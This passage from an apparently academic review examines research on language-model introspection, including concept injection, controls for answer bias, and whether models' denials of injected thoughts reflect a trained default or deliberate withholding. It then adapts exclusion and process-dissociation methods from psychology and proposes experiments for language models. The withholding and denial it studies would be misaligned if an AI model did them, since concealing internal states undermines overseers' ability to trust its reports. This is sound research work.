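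Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found information about the concept in Qwen 32B after the injection had ended. They asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, with the list shuffled, and read the answer at layer 62. Under the best prompt, the readout carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information. But the model identified the concept best under prompts where it detected the injection no better than chance. As Lederman and Mahowald point out, a trace of the concept can survive in the activations without leading the model to recognise that someone put it there.

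Requiring a model to both detect and identify the concept can hide partial success. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result under that requirement, but in the larger study the same model claimed detection in almost a third of coherent responses at its best layer.

Lederman and Mahowald also looked at trials in which the models coherently denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in clean trials, but it fell again in the late layers. Both models are much larger than Qwen 32B but show the same pattern.

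### Is it only a push towards YES?

Adding a large vector to a model's activations could make "yes" more likely as an answer to any question. The standard control is to inject the same concepts while asking something whose answer is clearly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Claude did not answer yes to such questions more often after an injection. Lindsey also told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to detect an injection. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

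Smaller models can fail this control completely. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B and adjusted its answers for its usual preference for NO. At the earliest layer and greatest strength, the model seemed to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy. But the injection raised the margin for YES by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in the same model.

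Controls that count answers or compare probabilities can miss such a push. An injection that raises the log-odds of YES by 3 moves its probability from 0.01% to only 0.2%, but from 20% to 83%. *Introspection or entropy?*, which covers 14 open models, traces the shifts to how confident the model already was in YES or NO under each prompt, and recommends comparing changes in logits. This problem applies to the main control in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' study, which used factual questions that the model already answered with near certainty. The probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on those questions, but by up to 25.8 points on four questions that often confuse models, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In the discussion of *Introspection or entropy?*, a commenter objects that the paper's experiment kept the injection on while the model answered, unlike the experiment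 on Qwen 32B.

Lederman and Mahowald's controls are more demanding. On ordinary questions whose correct answer is "no", injection mostly left the answers unchanged and lowered the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers. The signal on denied trials is therefore not just a general push towards "yes". Qwen's answers clearly moved from "no" to "yes" on only one question, which asked whether it had a special interest in fruits. This was probably due to its bias towards apples.

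Injection distorted answers more when the questions were closer to the detection prompt. In one test, Qwen read about another model and was asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into it. At many layers, injecting a thought into Qwen made it say "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. Even at a layer where it said "yes" more often about itself, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

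Lederman and Mahowald originally took the gap between claims about the model itself and claims about another model as evidence of direct access to internal states. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself removed most of the gap. Their remaining evidence favours some real detection, because false claims never became as common as true ones at the layers where the gap was large. But a bias towards accepting strange claims probably accounts for part of the hit rate at those layers.

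Hahami and colleagues avoided this bias by asking questions that a model cannot get right by leaning towards YES. They showed Llama-3.1-8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which. They injected each sentence in turn, so a preference for one number could not raise overall accuracy. Accuracy reached 88%, compared with 10% for guessing. In another test, they injected two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. After they corrected for the model's preference between the two positions, accuracy reached 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

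The same model's yes/no answers contained no evidence of detection beyond the general push, so an experimenter who ran only that test would have concluded that the model had nothing to report. However, the model succeeded only when the injection was in early layers, and its accuracy on both tests fell to chance when the injection was in later ones. Changing a sentence's activations in layer 2 is not very different from changing the sentence itself, so the model may have picked out the sentence that looked odd.

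### Altered activations or odd text?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) base a general objection on this in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They accept that a model can't pass the original test from the text alone, since the text is the same with and without an injection. But passing only requires the model to tell a normal trial from an abnormal one. A model that can sense something unusual would pass, even if it had no idea that the cause was in its activations.

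They therefore added a third kind of trial, leaving the activations alone and putting an odd instruction in the prompt, such as "You can't stop thinking about olives". When the only available answers were injection or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma3-27B detected real injections and rarely raised false alarms on normal trials, but they also labelled trials with odd instructions as injections.

In the main version of the experiment, the prompt then described three possibilities, and the model had to choose one: an injected thought, a manipulated prompt or no intervention. Llama performed near chance and chose "injected thought" too often. Gemma mostly chose "no intervention". Qwen2.5-72B, which had rarely reported injections even when it had only two options, reported an intervention of either kind in at most 7.7% of cases and did not distinguish between the two kinds.

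The result shows that a correct "yes" in the two-way test need not mean that the model has recognised a change to its activations. It is less clear that the models lack this ability. A model could have recognised the trials with the odd instruction just by reading the prompt, so failing at that suggests that the models had trouble with the three-way task itself or favoured particular options. Also, the best injection layer for Llama in the search was layer 2 of 80, where an injection should be especially hard to tell from a change in the text. Lindsey's results were best at much later layers.

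The best reply comes from a different experiment by Lederman and Mahowald. Before asking about an injection, they replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok.", with the name of a concept, such as "Bread." This made the conversation odd, but neither model ever claimed to detect an injection when there was none, so odd text alone was not enough to produce a "yes", at least in these two models. When there was an injection, the extra word helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them detect the injection. However, a single strange word is a milder anomaly than an order to think about olives, and nobody has matched the two kinds of disturbance for strength.

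In another partial answer, Lindsey found that Claude models could often copy out a sentence correctly and also name a word injected over the same tokens, so the injection did not simply replace the text they read. Lindsey did not ask them in that test where the word had come from. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their signal would distinguish injections from changes to the text. They claim only that the model can report interventions, not that it monitors its own thinking.

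Singh and colleagues also criticise a design that seems to test self-knowledge more directly. Ji-An and colleagues adapted it in 2025 from biofeedback, in which people learn to control a signal from their own body by watching it. A researcher records a model's hidden states for many sentences and labels each sentence "high" or "low" according to how far its hidden state lies along some direction. The model sees some of the labelled sentences and must predict the label of a new one. Because the labels come from the model's own activations, good predictions look like introspection.

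But one of these directions came from a probe trained to recognise unethical actions, so a model could predict the labels by judging the ethics of each sentence. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that the direction no longer tracked ethics, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. For directions that did not come from labels, a simple classifier that saw only the input embeddings predicted about as well as the models did. The design therefore does not establish that the models have access to their internal states. The drop after shuffling does not rule out such access either, because an arbitrary direction may also be harder to learn from a few examples.

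### Trained default or withholding?

Whether a model is withholding something depends on what it detected. If it registers only that something is unusual, it does not know that a researcher has injected a thought, so answering "No" does not deny something it knows. In terms of Shanks and St. John's information criterion, the internal signal and the question might concern different things. The signals on denied trials show detection, and the contrast with unrelated questions suggests that they are related to the question about injections, but they do not show that the models represent the injection as an injection.

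Evidence of access varies between models. In Qwen 32B, an ordinary prompt was enough to elicit many correct reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour and could still be decoded where the model formed its answer, but no way of asking produced more reports than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The model could learn to name the state without error, but that shows what training can add. On this evidence, the model had not been withholding reports before training.

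Most of the evidence on these denials fits a trained default of answering no. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, many gates in Gemma were associated with negative answers to questions in general. In OLMo, preference training on any one subject area produced some ability to tell injected trials from clean ones, and removing any one area did not prevent it, so the ability did not require training specifically on denying inner states. In Qwen 32B, meaningless filler and a vaguer question improved detection, and it is hard to see why either would end a policy of hiding injections.

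The refusal experiment is the strongest evidence that the denials are closer to a policy. Removing one direction made Gemma report many more injections, and four other models changed similarly. Training may have made these models reluctant to claim any unusual inner state, which would be a policy if their sensitivity stayed the same. The hit and false-alarm rates are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it, because the original false-alarm rate is too close to zero to measure $d'$ well. Macar and colleagues also note that removing the direction may have opened new routes for the signal. The suppressed "yes" is therefore better described as a trained default than as withholding, and a reluctance to make claims about inner states may reinforce that default.

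## What does failing to leave something out show?

When Gemma denied an injection, its answer didn't show whether it could have used the signal. The exclusion task addresses this problem by exposing a respondent to an item and then asking for any answer except that item. A respondent who can use the information will avoid the item, while one who is influenced by it but can't control the influence will tend to give it anyway.

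### A flashed word and three letters

Debner and Jacoby (1994), in *Unconscious Perception*, flashed a word such as "scalp" for 50 or 500 milliseconds between two other words. Half a second later, participants saw the stem "sca" and had to complete it with a five-letter word that had not just appeared, such as "scale". On trials where the flashed word did not fit the stem, participants gave the target completion (here "scalp") 34% of the time by coincidence, and this rate served as the baseline.

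When the word was flashed for 500 milliseconds, participants used it only 10% of the time. To get so far below the baseline, they must usually have known which word to avoid. When it was flashed for 50 milliseconds, they used it 50% of the time, so the flash had made them more likely to give the word they had been told to avoid. Seeing the word clearly cannot explain this increase, because it would have lowered the rate.

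In three further experiments, Debner and Jacoby kept the duration constant and divided people's attention instead. In the divided-attention condition, participants had to add two digits that appeared on either side of the flashed word. In the full-attention condition, the digits appeared later, beside the stem.

| Experiment | What made the word hard to notice | Baseline | Forbidden word used when hard to notice | Forbidden word used when easy to notice |
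|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 ms instead of 500 ms | 34% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | adding digits, word shown for 150 ms | 33% | 42% | 9% |
| 3 | adding digits, word shown for 100 ms | 32% | 60% | 16% |
| 4 | adding digits, word shown for 83 ms | 35% | 48% | 20% |

In the fourth experiment, the colour of the stem indicated whether participants should use the flashed word or avoid it. They learned this only after the word had gone, so their failures to avoid words can't be explained by a decision to ignore the ones they would have to avoid.

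In *Parallels between Perception without Attention and Perception without Awareness*, Merikle and Joordens (1997) interpret a rate below baseline as a sign that people perceived the word consciously more often than unconsciously, and a rate above baseline as a sign of the reverse. A rate at baseline is ambiguous. If a participant sees and avoids the word on half the trials, and on the other half the flash doubles the chance of giving it from the 34% baseline to 68%, the overall rate is still 34%, as if the word had no effect.

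Participants can also avoid a word without being able to recall it. They may think of "scalp", recognise it as the word that has just appeared, and pick another. Successful exclusion therefore shows that the information can control an answer, but not quite that the respondent could state it unprompted.

### The cautious participant

A participant who half-saw the word might not trust the impression enough to act on it. In that case, they would fail to exclude the word because their criterion was strict, not because they were unaware of it. Michael Snodgrass raised this objection in 2002, and two later experiments support it.

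Sandberg, Del Pin and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence of weak conscious experiences in the exclusion task*, had 16 people rate how clearly they had seen the flashed word after completing each stem. With no word on the screen, participants gave the target completion 12% of the time. They exceeded that rate when they reported no experience of the word, and by almost as much when they reported a weak glimpse. They fell below it when they reported an almost clear or clear experience. People can therefore fail to exclude a word even though they noticed something. But the rating scale defined a weak glimpse as a feeling that something had appeared, without any content, so a participant with only that feeling would not know which word to avoid.

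*Variability in response criteria affects estimates of conscious identification* (Bengson and Hutchison, 2007) tested whether participants could avoid words related in meaning to a flashed word. A participant might see "cash" for 38 milliseconds and then have to complete "mo" with a word unrelated to "cash", which rules out "money". Participants also reported the flashed word if they had seen it. The third of participants who reported the fewest words used the forbidden completion 8 percentage points more often than baseline on trials where they reported nothing. The third who reported the most words showed no such increase. When the researchers told a new group to guess the flashed word on every trial, correct reports rose from 16% to 21%, and participants no longer used the forbidden completion more often than baseline.

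That is good evidence that the criterion matters, but the effect it was tested on was small. In the first group as a whole, people used the forbidden completion on unreported trials only 2 points more often than baseline, which was not significant, whereas Debner and Jacoby's increases ranged from 9 to 28 points. Dropping the reported trials also causes a selection problem, because encouraging people to guess moves some half-seen words out of the unreported set.

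Debner and Jacoby replied to critics that a criterion account treats unconscious perception as merely a weaker form of conscious perception. They pointed out that dividing attention, by contrast, reduced people's control over the word but not the word's influence. Their argument depends on combining exclusion with inclusion instructions. Persaud and McLeod (2014) also defend the task, arguing in *Demonstrations of subconscious processing with the binary exclusion task* that a two-option version provides a reliable and sensitive measure of awareness.

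Whatever the outcome of that dispute, caution alone cannot raise the rate above baseline. It can explain why a participant didn't block "scalp", but not why "scalp" came to mind more often than usual. An above-baseline rate therefore shows that the word had an influence the participant did not control. It is less certain whether the participant could have controlled it. Bengson and Hutchison mention evidence that people exclude better when highly motivated, so a researcher testing a language model should try more than one instruction before concluding that it cannot exclude something.

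### Telling a model not to mention a white bear

Most comparable work on language models starts from a different psychological experiment, in which people tried not to think of a white bear and found it hard. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 5,000 prompts to look for this effect in nine open models with up to 20 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a topic, an instruction not to mention a certain word, and up to 1,024 tokens of filler text. The researchers then measured the probability that the model would produce the forbidden word next.

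They called it a rebound if this probability was higher than its average after the longest fillers. For example, if the probability is 0.08% after a short filler and 0.01% after the longest ones, the rebound is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, but the model would still hardly ever write the word at that point. Rebound was strongest with filler related to the topic and weakest with repetitive filler. The largest newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little rebound or even the reverse.

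The baseline is a problem because both sides of the comparison use prompts that contain the forbidden word. A recently mentioned word might well be more probable than one mentioned a thousand tokens ago, even if nobody had forbidden it. Mann and colleagues also ran neutral prompts without the instruction, which would make a better baseline, but they didn't use these for their main rebound figures. The results are therefore weak evidence that forbidding a word makes a model more likely to produce it.

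Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared how models represent forbidden and absent concepts. For example, they asked a model to describe an arctic environment and either said nothing about white bears, asked it to include one, or told it not to mention one. They trained probes to recognise each of 17 concepts in a model's hidden states. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average probe score at positions associated with the concept was 0.26 when the concept was absent, 0.83 when it was forbidden and 0.90 when it was requested.

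Forbidding a concept thus usually left it slightly less recoverable than requesting it, but far more recoverable than never mentioning it. In a few comparisons in early layers, forbidden concepts were more recoverable than requested ones. The usual order also held when the prompt forbade a description, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", instead of the name. With descriptions, Llama's average scores were 0.14 for absent, 0.55 for forbidden and 0.77 for requested concepts, and two other models gave similar results.

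The models' outputs are more relevant to exclusion. Llama named the concept in 48.3% of outputs when asked to include it, 10.0% when the prompt didn't mention it and 0% when the prompt forbade it. But Ramnauth and Scassellati dropped outputs that named a forbidden concept from their analyses of the suppression conditions, so the 0% doesn't show that Llama always left the concept out. In the condition that forbade the concept by name, 375 of 408 outputs remained. If all 33 missing outputs were dropped for naming the concept, the true rate was 8.1%, only slightly below the 10.0% baseline.

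They also measured how close each output was in meaning to the concept. Outputs were slightly closer when the concept was forbidden than when it was absent (0.285 against 0.273), which they interpret as leakage. Forbidding something unrelated, such as flowers, brought outputs even closer to the original concept, at 0.297. The models therefore used the concept less when it was forbidden than when something unrelated was. Some of this difference may arise because outputs that named the concept were dropped from the forbidden condition but kept in the unrelated one. Either way, the small rise over the absent condition is poor evidence that the models failed to exclude the concept.

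### Thoughts and answers that should stay hidden

Lindsey's study of concept injection also tested whether Claude models can control what they represent. Lindsey told the models to write out a sentence about an old photograph while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations during the sentence matched a vector for "aquariums", using vectors for unrelated words as a baseline. The match was above baseline under both instructions, but higher when the models were told to think about aquariums. Promising a reward or a punishment for thinking about them had a similar effect.

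The difference between the two instructions is evidence of some control, because both prompts contained the word. The elevated match under "don't think" is less informative, because reading "aquariums" could have caused it. A prompt that mentioned aquariums without any instruction about thinking would be a better comparison than unrelated words. In the more recent models, the trace faded to baseline by the last layer, so the concept could be present in the middle layers without much effect on the next word.

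*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can keep an answer out of its reasoning. Developers sometimes have questions and good answers but no reasoning to train on, so they show a model both and have it write the reasoning. In one condition, Peng and colleagues told the model not to reveal the answer until the end.

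They measured how much the words of the reasoning overlapped with those of the answer, and how much the reasoning depended on the answer at each step. For the second measure, they calculated how uncertain a model was about each next token with and without the answer in view. If the average uncertainty is 1.2 bits without the answer and 0.9 with it, the dependence is 0.3 bits per token. They then scaled both measures, using the answer itself and reasoning written without it as reference points.

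When the model was told not to reveal the answer, word overlap fell from 41.9 to 40.2, but step-by-step dependence rose from 47.5 to 52.5. A more forceful instruction gave almost the same result. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, as people seem to do when told not to think of a white bear.

That may be right, but the rise in dependence does not by itself show that exclusion failed. If a model avoids a specific answer, its wording will depend on that answer, just as a participant's switch from "scalp" to "scale" depends on "scalp". The model was also supposed to write reasoning that led to the answer, so some dependence was part of the task. The word overlap is a better sign of failure, since it barely fell, although the instruction allowed the answer at the end.

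### What a full exclusion test would need

None of these experiments is a complete exclusion task, mainly because the prompt supplies the forbidden item. Debner and Jacoby told participants to avoid the word that had just flashed, without saying which word it was, so participants had to have picked up the word from the flash to follow the instruction. The prompt "Do not mention white bears" names what to avoid. A trace of white bears in the model's hidden states is therefore no surprise, and leaving them out of the answer shows only that the model can follow the instruction. In the reasoning study, the answer was also visible to the model.

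A better test would present the item earlier and never name it in the instruction. For example, a researcher could give a model a long document that contains "scalp" once, and later ask for a five-letter word that begins with "sca" and does not occur in the document. In the no-exposure runs, another word would replace "scalp" in the document and everything else would stay the same, including the instruction to avoid words from the document.

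Suppose the model answers "scalp" in 20% of 1,000 no-exposure runs, each with a different document. If it answers "scalp" in 6% of 1,000 runs with exposure, it can use the earlier word to control its answer. If the rate is 35%, the word has influenced the answer without the model controlling that influence. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 35% rate, which is more than seven standard errors above baseline. A rate of 20% would not show whether the word had no effect or whether influence and control cancelled out.

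The researcher should also include documents where the word is easy to find, such as in the last sentence. If the model fails there too, it may not have understood the instruction. To address the objection about cautious participants, the researcher could tell the model in some runs to avoid any word it even suspects was in the document. If it then excludes "scalp" but not similar words that never appeared, it had usable information and had been applying a strict criterion.

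A language model can look back at any part of the text in its context, so a single word in a document may be too easy to exclude. Concept injection could provide a weaker signal. The researcher would inject a vector for "bread" for a while, stop, and then ask the model to name any food except one that matches an injected thought. The vector's push towards the word "bread" would work against a correct answer. If the model says "bread" less often than in runs without an injection, and injecting other foods doesn't have the same effect, that push cannot explain the drop.

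### Why failure counts against withholding

To withhold an item, a model has to be able to keep it out of its answers. A model that is told to avoid an item but still produces it more often than baseline seems to lack the control that selective withholding requires. The same applies to Debner and Jacoby's participants. Someone who had read "scalp" and was only pretending not to have seen it could easily have written "scale" instead.

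A model could fail the exclusion task on purpose or because it misunderstood the task, which is why the runs with an easily found word matter. Some forms of withholding also need little control over which item is withheld. A model that answers "I can't discuss the document" to every question would keep "scalp" out of its replies without having to recognise it, even if it would fail to avoid the word when completing a stem. Exclusion failure is therefore the strongest evidence against withholding when the suspected withholding also requires the model to answer normally but leave one thing out.

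A model that successfully excludes a word may be withholding information, but its success doesn't establish this, because it was told to avoid the word. It would be more suspicious if a model reliably avoided "scalp" in the stem task and then, when asked directly, denied that the document contained the word. Its first answers would show that it could use the information, so having missed the word could not explain the denial. The researcher would still have to find out whether the denial came from a policy or from a habit of answering no.

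## Can process dissociation separate automatic from controlled use of information in a model?

If participants in the exclusion condition give the forbidden word at the baseline rate, the word may have had no influence, or its influence and their control may have cancelled out. Process dissociation, which Larry Jacoby introduced in 1991, can tell these cases apart. It adds an inclusion condition, in which participants should give the word if they can, and uses the rates from both conditions to estimate how often people control their use of the information and how often it influences them automatically.

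### Two rates and two unknowns

Suppose participants have seen the word "scalp" and must complete the stem "sca". Let $C$ be the probability that they can use their memory of the word as the instruction requires, and $A$ the probability that "scalp" comes out anyway when they can't. Under inclusion, they give the word either through control or, if control fails, automatically:

$$I = C + (1-C)A.$$

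Under exclusion, control keeps the word out, so it appears only when control fails and the automatic influence produces it:

$$E = (1-C)A.$$

The two rates differ by exactly $C$, and dividing $E$ by $1-C$ leaves $A$:

$$C = I - E, \qquad A = \frac{E}{1-C}.$$

If participants give "scalp" 70% of the time under inclusion and 30% under exclusion, then $C$ is 0.40 and $A$ is 0.30/0.60, or 0.50.

This resolves the ambiguous case. Suppose people give "scalp" 34% of the time under exclusion, the same rate as when they have never seen it. If their inclusion rate is also 34%, $C$ is zero and $A$ is 0.34, so seeing the word had no effect. If their inclusion rate is 84%, $C$ is 0.50 and $A$ is 0.68, twice the baseline. $A$ always has to be compared with a baseline because it includes cases where people would have given the word without having seen it.

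The method fails when exclusion is perfect. If $E$ is zero, the formula gives an $A$ of zero whatever the true value. Suppose the participants with a $C$ of 0.40 and an $A$ of 0.50 become so cautious under exclusion that they reject every word that feels at all familiar. Their exclusion rate drops to zero while their inclusion rate stays at 70%, and the equations give a $C$ of 0.70 and an $A$ of zero. Small samples cause a similar error. With a true $C$ of 0.95 and a true $A$ of 0.50, a participant gives the forbidden word only 2.5% of the time and has a 36% chance of never giving it in 40 trials.

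### Independence and guessing

The equations multiply $A$ by $1-C$, which is right only if control and automatic influence are independent. Curran and Hintzman (1995) challenged this assumption in *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*. A word that is easy to remember may also come to mind easily, and control would then fail mostly on words whose automatic influence is weak.

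Suppose that for half the words $C$ is 0.7 and $A$ is 0.8, and for the other half they are 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are again 0.40 and 0.50, but the inclusion rate is now 61% and the exclusion rate 21%. The equations still give the correct $C$ of 0.40, but they give an $A$ of 0.35 instead of 0.50.

Jacoby and colleagues replied in *In defense of functional independence* that even extremely high correlations across words probably have trivial effects, and that Curran and Hintzman had probably violated other conditions for using the procedure. The size of the error depends on how much the words differ. If the controlled and automatic values are 0.5 and 0.6 for one half of the words and 0.3 and 0.4 for the other, the correlation is still perfect, but the estimate of $A$ is 0.48, close enough to the true average of 0.50 for most purposes.

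One of those other conditions concerns how participants search for an answer. When the experiments in *Invariance in Automatic Influences of Memory* encouraged people to retrieve the studied word directly, dividing their attention or changing the study time affected $C$ and left $A$ about the same, as the method requires. When the experiments encouraged people to think of any completion first and then check whether they had studied it, the estimates became paradoxical. With that strategy, control can act only on words that have already come to mind. In the extreme case, $I$ equals $A$ and $E$ equals $A - C$, so rates of 70% and 30% imply an $A$ of 0.70 instead of 0.50.

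$A$ is also not always as automatic as its name suggests. In *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory*, the estimate of $A$ changed with the mix of test items and with whether participants' attention was divided during the test.

Guessing distorts the estimates too, especially if people guess differently under the two instructions. One correction adds guessing probabilities to the equations. Another uses signal detection theory and treats familiarity as a graded quantity with a criterion. When Yonelinas and Jacoby (1996), in *Response Bias and the Process-Dissociation Procedure*, compared the two on existing data, the signal detection version worked slightly better. The first is easier to apply to a word that a respondent either gives or doesn't give. If $R$ is the chance of giving the target by guessing, each equation gains a term:

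$$I = C + (1-C)A + (1-C)(1-A)R_I,$$

$$E = (1-C)A + (1-C)(1-A)R_E.$$

The researcher estimates the guessing rates, $R_I$ and $R_E$, from respondents who never saw the target. If both are 0.20, inclusion and exclusion rates of 70% and 30% still give a $C$ of 0.40, but $A$ falls from 0.50 to about 0.38. If the guessing rates were instead 25% under inclusion and 15% under exclusion, respondents who knew nothing would appear to have a $C$ of 0.10.

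### People who could not avoid a sequence they had learned

Researchers went on to test these assumptions with sequence learning tasks. Participants press the key that matches a target's position on a screen, and the positions follow a hidden sequence. Participants speed up as they learn the sequence, but often cannot describe it afterwards.

In 2001 Arnaud Destrebecqz and Axel Cleeremans asked trained participants to produce a series of key presses that resembled the sequence, and then one that did not. One group had trained with a quarter-second pause before each new target, and the other with no pause. The no-pause group produced fragments of the sequence about equally often under both instructions, and more often than chance even when trying to avoid them. The similar rates suggested a $C$ of zero and purely automatic knowledge. The group with a pause could follow the exclusion instruction.

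Each group had only 12 people, and later results were less clear. Barth reports that most later studies found a difference between inclusion and exclusion even without a pause, so those participants had some control. Some studies again found exclusion rates above baseline, but others did not. Two of the studies that failed to find this effect used the rate at which people produced a sequence they had not learned as the baseline, instead of a fixed chance value.

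Stahl, Barth and Haider (2015, part of Barth's thesis) showed that guessing can look like knowledge. One group trained on random positions, so there was no sequence to learn. They produced the responses that counted as correct 25.1% of the time under inclusion and 22.8% under exclusion, and so appeared to have explicit knowledge under the standard analysis. A second group, trained on more structured material, seemed to have both explicit and implicit knowledge. When the researchers used the random group's rates as $R_I$ and $R_E$, the second group's $C$ fell to 0.001 and its $A$ to 0.047.

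Barth, Stahl and Haider then tested whether $C$ is the same under both instructions. The original equations cannot test this, because two rates can determine only two unknowns. After training, the researchers therefore told some participants that one particular position usually followed another, so these participants certainly had explicit knowledge of that step. In the first experiment, with 147 people, revealing more steps raised the overall inclusion rate but did not significantly lower the exclusion rate. People could avoid a revealed step more often than chance only in some conditions, and practice at avoiding specific steps helped.

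In two further experiments, the researchers varied both the revealed steps and the regularity of the training sequence, so they could estimate $C$ separately for each instruction. $C$ was higher under inclusion by between 0.08 and 0.54 in one experiment and between 0.27 and 0.63 in the other. $A$ differed by at most 0.03 in the first and showed no reliable difference in the second. Barth also cites other researchers who found the same problem with $C$ in three tasks.

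This error can make people appear to have implicit knowledge when they have none. Suppose people control their knowledge 60% of the time under inclusion but only 20% under exclusion, and otherwise guess among five positions. Their inclusion rate is 68% and their exclusion rate is 16%. The standard equations then give a $C$ of 0.52 and an $A$ of 0.33, well above the 0.20 that guessing would produce. An $A$ above baseline is therefore weak evidence of automatic influence unless the experimenter has checked that people apply their knowledge equally well under both instructions.

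### The nearest work on language models

No published study seems to have given a language model both instructions and then estimated $C$ and $A$ from its answers. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) uses a form of process dissociation, but to measure people's moral inclinations. It compares dilemmas in which the harmful act would produce the best outcome with dilemmas in which it wouldn't.

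In *Automatic or Controlled*, Ren and Wang (2026) studied a related question in 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models classified nouns such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each target noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other items in between. Ren and Wang measured priming as the change in the logit margin for the correct answer between the first and the last appearance.

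The margin rose by 5.0 to 6.9 in all seven base models, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by roughly 150 to 1,000. The number of items in between made no difference. In the eight instruction-tuned models, priming was mostly weaker and usually faded as that number grew, and in two of them repetition made the margin worse. The two groups also differed in this way when they had to fill a gap in a sentence. Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically, while instruction-tuned models use controlled processing.

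Ren and Wang define control differently from Jacoby. They call processing automatic if the stimulus drives it and it is robust to changes in context, and controlled if it depends on context. They never asked a model to use a repeated word in one condition and avoid it in another. In the main task, the earlier answer "tiger: living" helped the model whether it copied the label automatically or under control, so the result resembles an inclusion rate alone. An inclusion rate of 70% fits a $C$ of 0.70 with an $A$ of zero, a $C$ of zero with an $A$ of 0.70, or many combinations in between.

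Much of the priming in base models came from the earlier answers, not the repeated word. When Ren and Wang replaced those answers with dots, base models kept only about 15% of the effect, and seven of the eight instruction-tuned models did worse on repeated words. In the test closest to an exclusion condition, they swapped the two answer labels partway through, so that copying the old label led to an error. Three of the seven base models still showed significant priming, but none of the instruction-tuned models did. However, this test had no matching inclusion condition, and Ren and Wang acknowledge that the instruction-tuned models might have learned to avoid repetition.

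*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to measure implicit memory directly. Its 300 items fall into three groups. The first group teaches a model an unusual rule, distracts it for up to 15 turns and tests whether it applies the rule on its first attempt. The second pairs a cue with a bad outcome, such as a software tool failing, and tests whether the model avoids the tool when the cue returns. The third tests priming by giving the model a vivid paragraph, for example about the deep sea, and checking whether the paragraph's themes appear in a later creative task. A control version replaces the paragraph with dull technical text. The best of 17 models scored 65.3% overall.

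The benchmark does not separate automatic from controlled use either. No item has paired inclusion and exclusion instructions, so a model that avoids the failing tool may do so automatically, or may be able to state what went wrong and act on it. Five doctoral students scored 100% on the whole benchmark, which suggests that deliberate reasoning is enough to do well. Models averaged only 17.6% on three tasks that required them to suppress a habit and 75.0% on three that required them to adopt a preference. This gap is not clear evidence of poor control, because the tasks differed in content and nobody had told the models what to avoid. A model that kept using jargon with a confused user might have failed to infer that it should stop.

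### A design that would estimate both

Adding a second instruction is enough to turn the exclusion test with a long document that contains "scalp" once, as a hint for the stem "sca", into process dissociation. The inclusion instruction, given after the document, is to give a five-letter word from the document that begins with "sca" or, if the model can't, the first word that fits. The exclusion instruction is still to give a five-letter word with that stem that is not in the document. The runs without "scalp" now use both instructions, to measure $R_I$ and $R_E$.

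The exclusion instruction has to tell the model to give an answer other than the hinted word. If it only told the model to ignore the hint, a model in full control would still say "scalp" by coincidence at the baseline rate. With a $C$ of 0.40, an $A$ of 0.50 and a baseline of 20%, the exclusion rate would then be 38% instead of 30%, and the estimate of $C$ would be 0.32.

It also helps to put the instruction after the document. A decoder-only model attends only to earlier text, so the instruction then cannot change any hidden state within the document. The researcher can process the document once, store the results and continue from them with each instruction. Apart from rounding errors, the model then has the same internal states for the hint in both conditions. Experiments on people cannot guarantee this. Debner and Jacoby came close by revealing the instruction only after the flashed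 word had gone, but a participant still could not experience the same trial twice.

$C$ and $A$ could still differ between the two instructions, because later layers and positions may use the hint differently once the instruction has appeared. For example, the words "not in the document" might make the model attend more to the document or push it towards unusual completions.

Suppose that over 1,000 documents the inclusion rate is 55%, the exclusion rate is 35%, and the baseline is 20% for both. $C$ is then 0.20, with a margin of error of about 0.04. Control fails in the other 80% of cases, and the model says "scalp" in 0.35/0.80, or 44%, of those. Correcting for guessing gives an $A$ of 0.30. The exclusion rate alone could not have shown that the model controlled its use of the word for some documents.

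Running each document under both instructions also allows a check that is impossible with people. If the program always picks the most likely token, each document gives one answer per instruction. According to the equations, guessing is the only way the model can say "scalp" under exclusion but not under inclusion. With the figures above, and independent guesses under the two instructions, that should happen in about 90 of the 1,000 documents. If it happens in 200, the rates could still be 55% and 35%, but the equations would not describe the model. It might, for instance, be overlooking the "not" in some of the prompts.

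The researcher can use Barth's method to test whether control is equally effective under both instructions. For some documents, the prompt would state, just before the instruction, that "scalp" appeared in the text. If the model then always gives the word under inclusion but still gives it fairly often under exclusion, it is failing to apply information it has just received. Repeating the word in some documents would vary its influence, which helps to estimate $C$ separately for each instruction.

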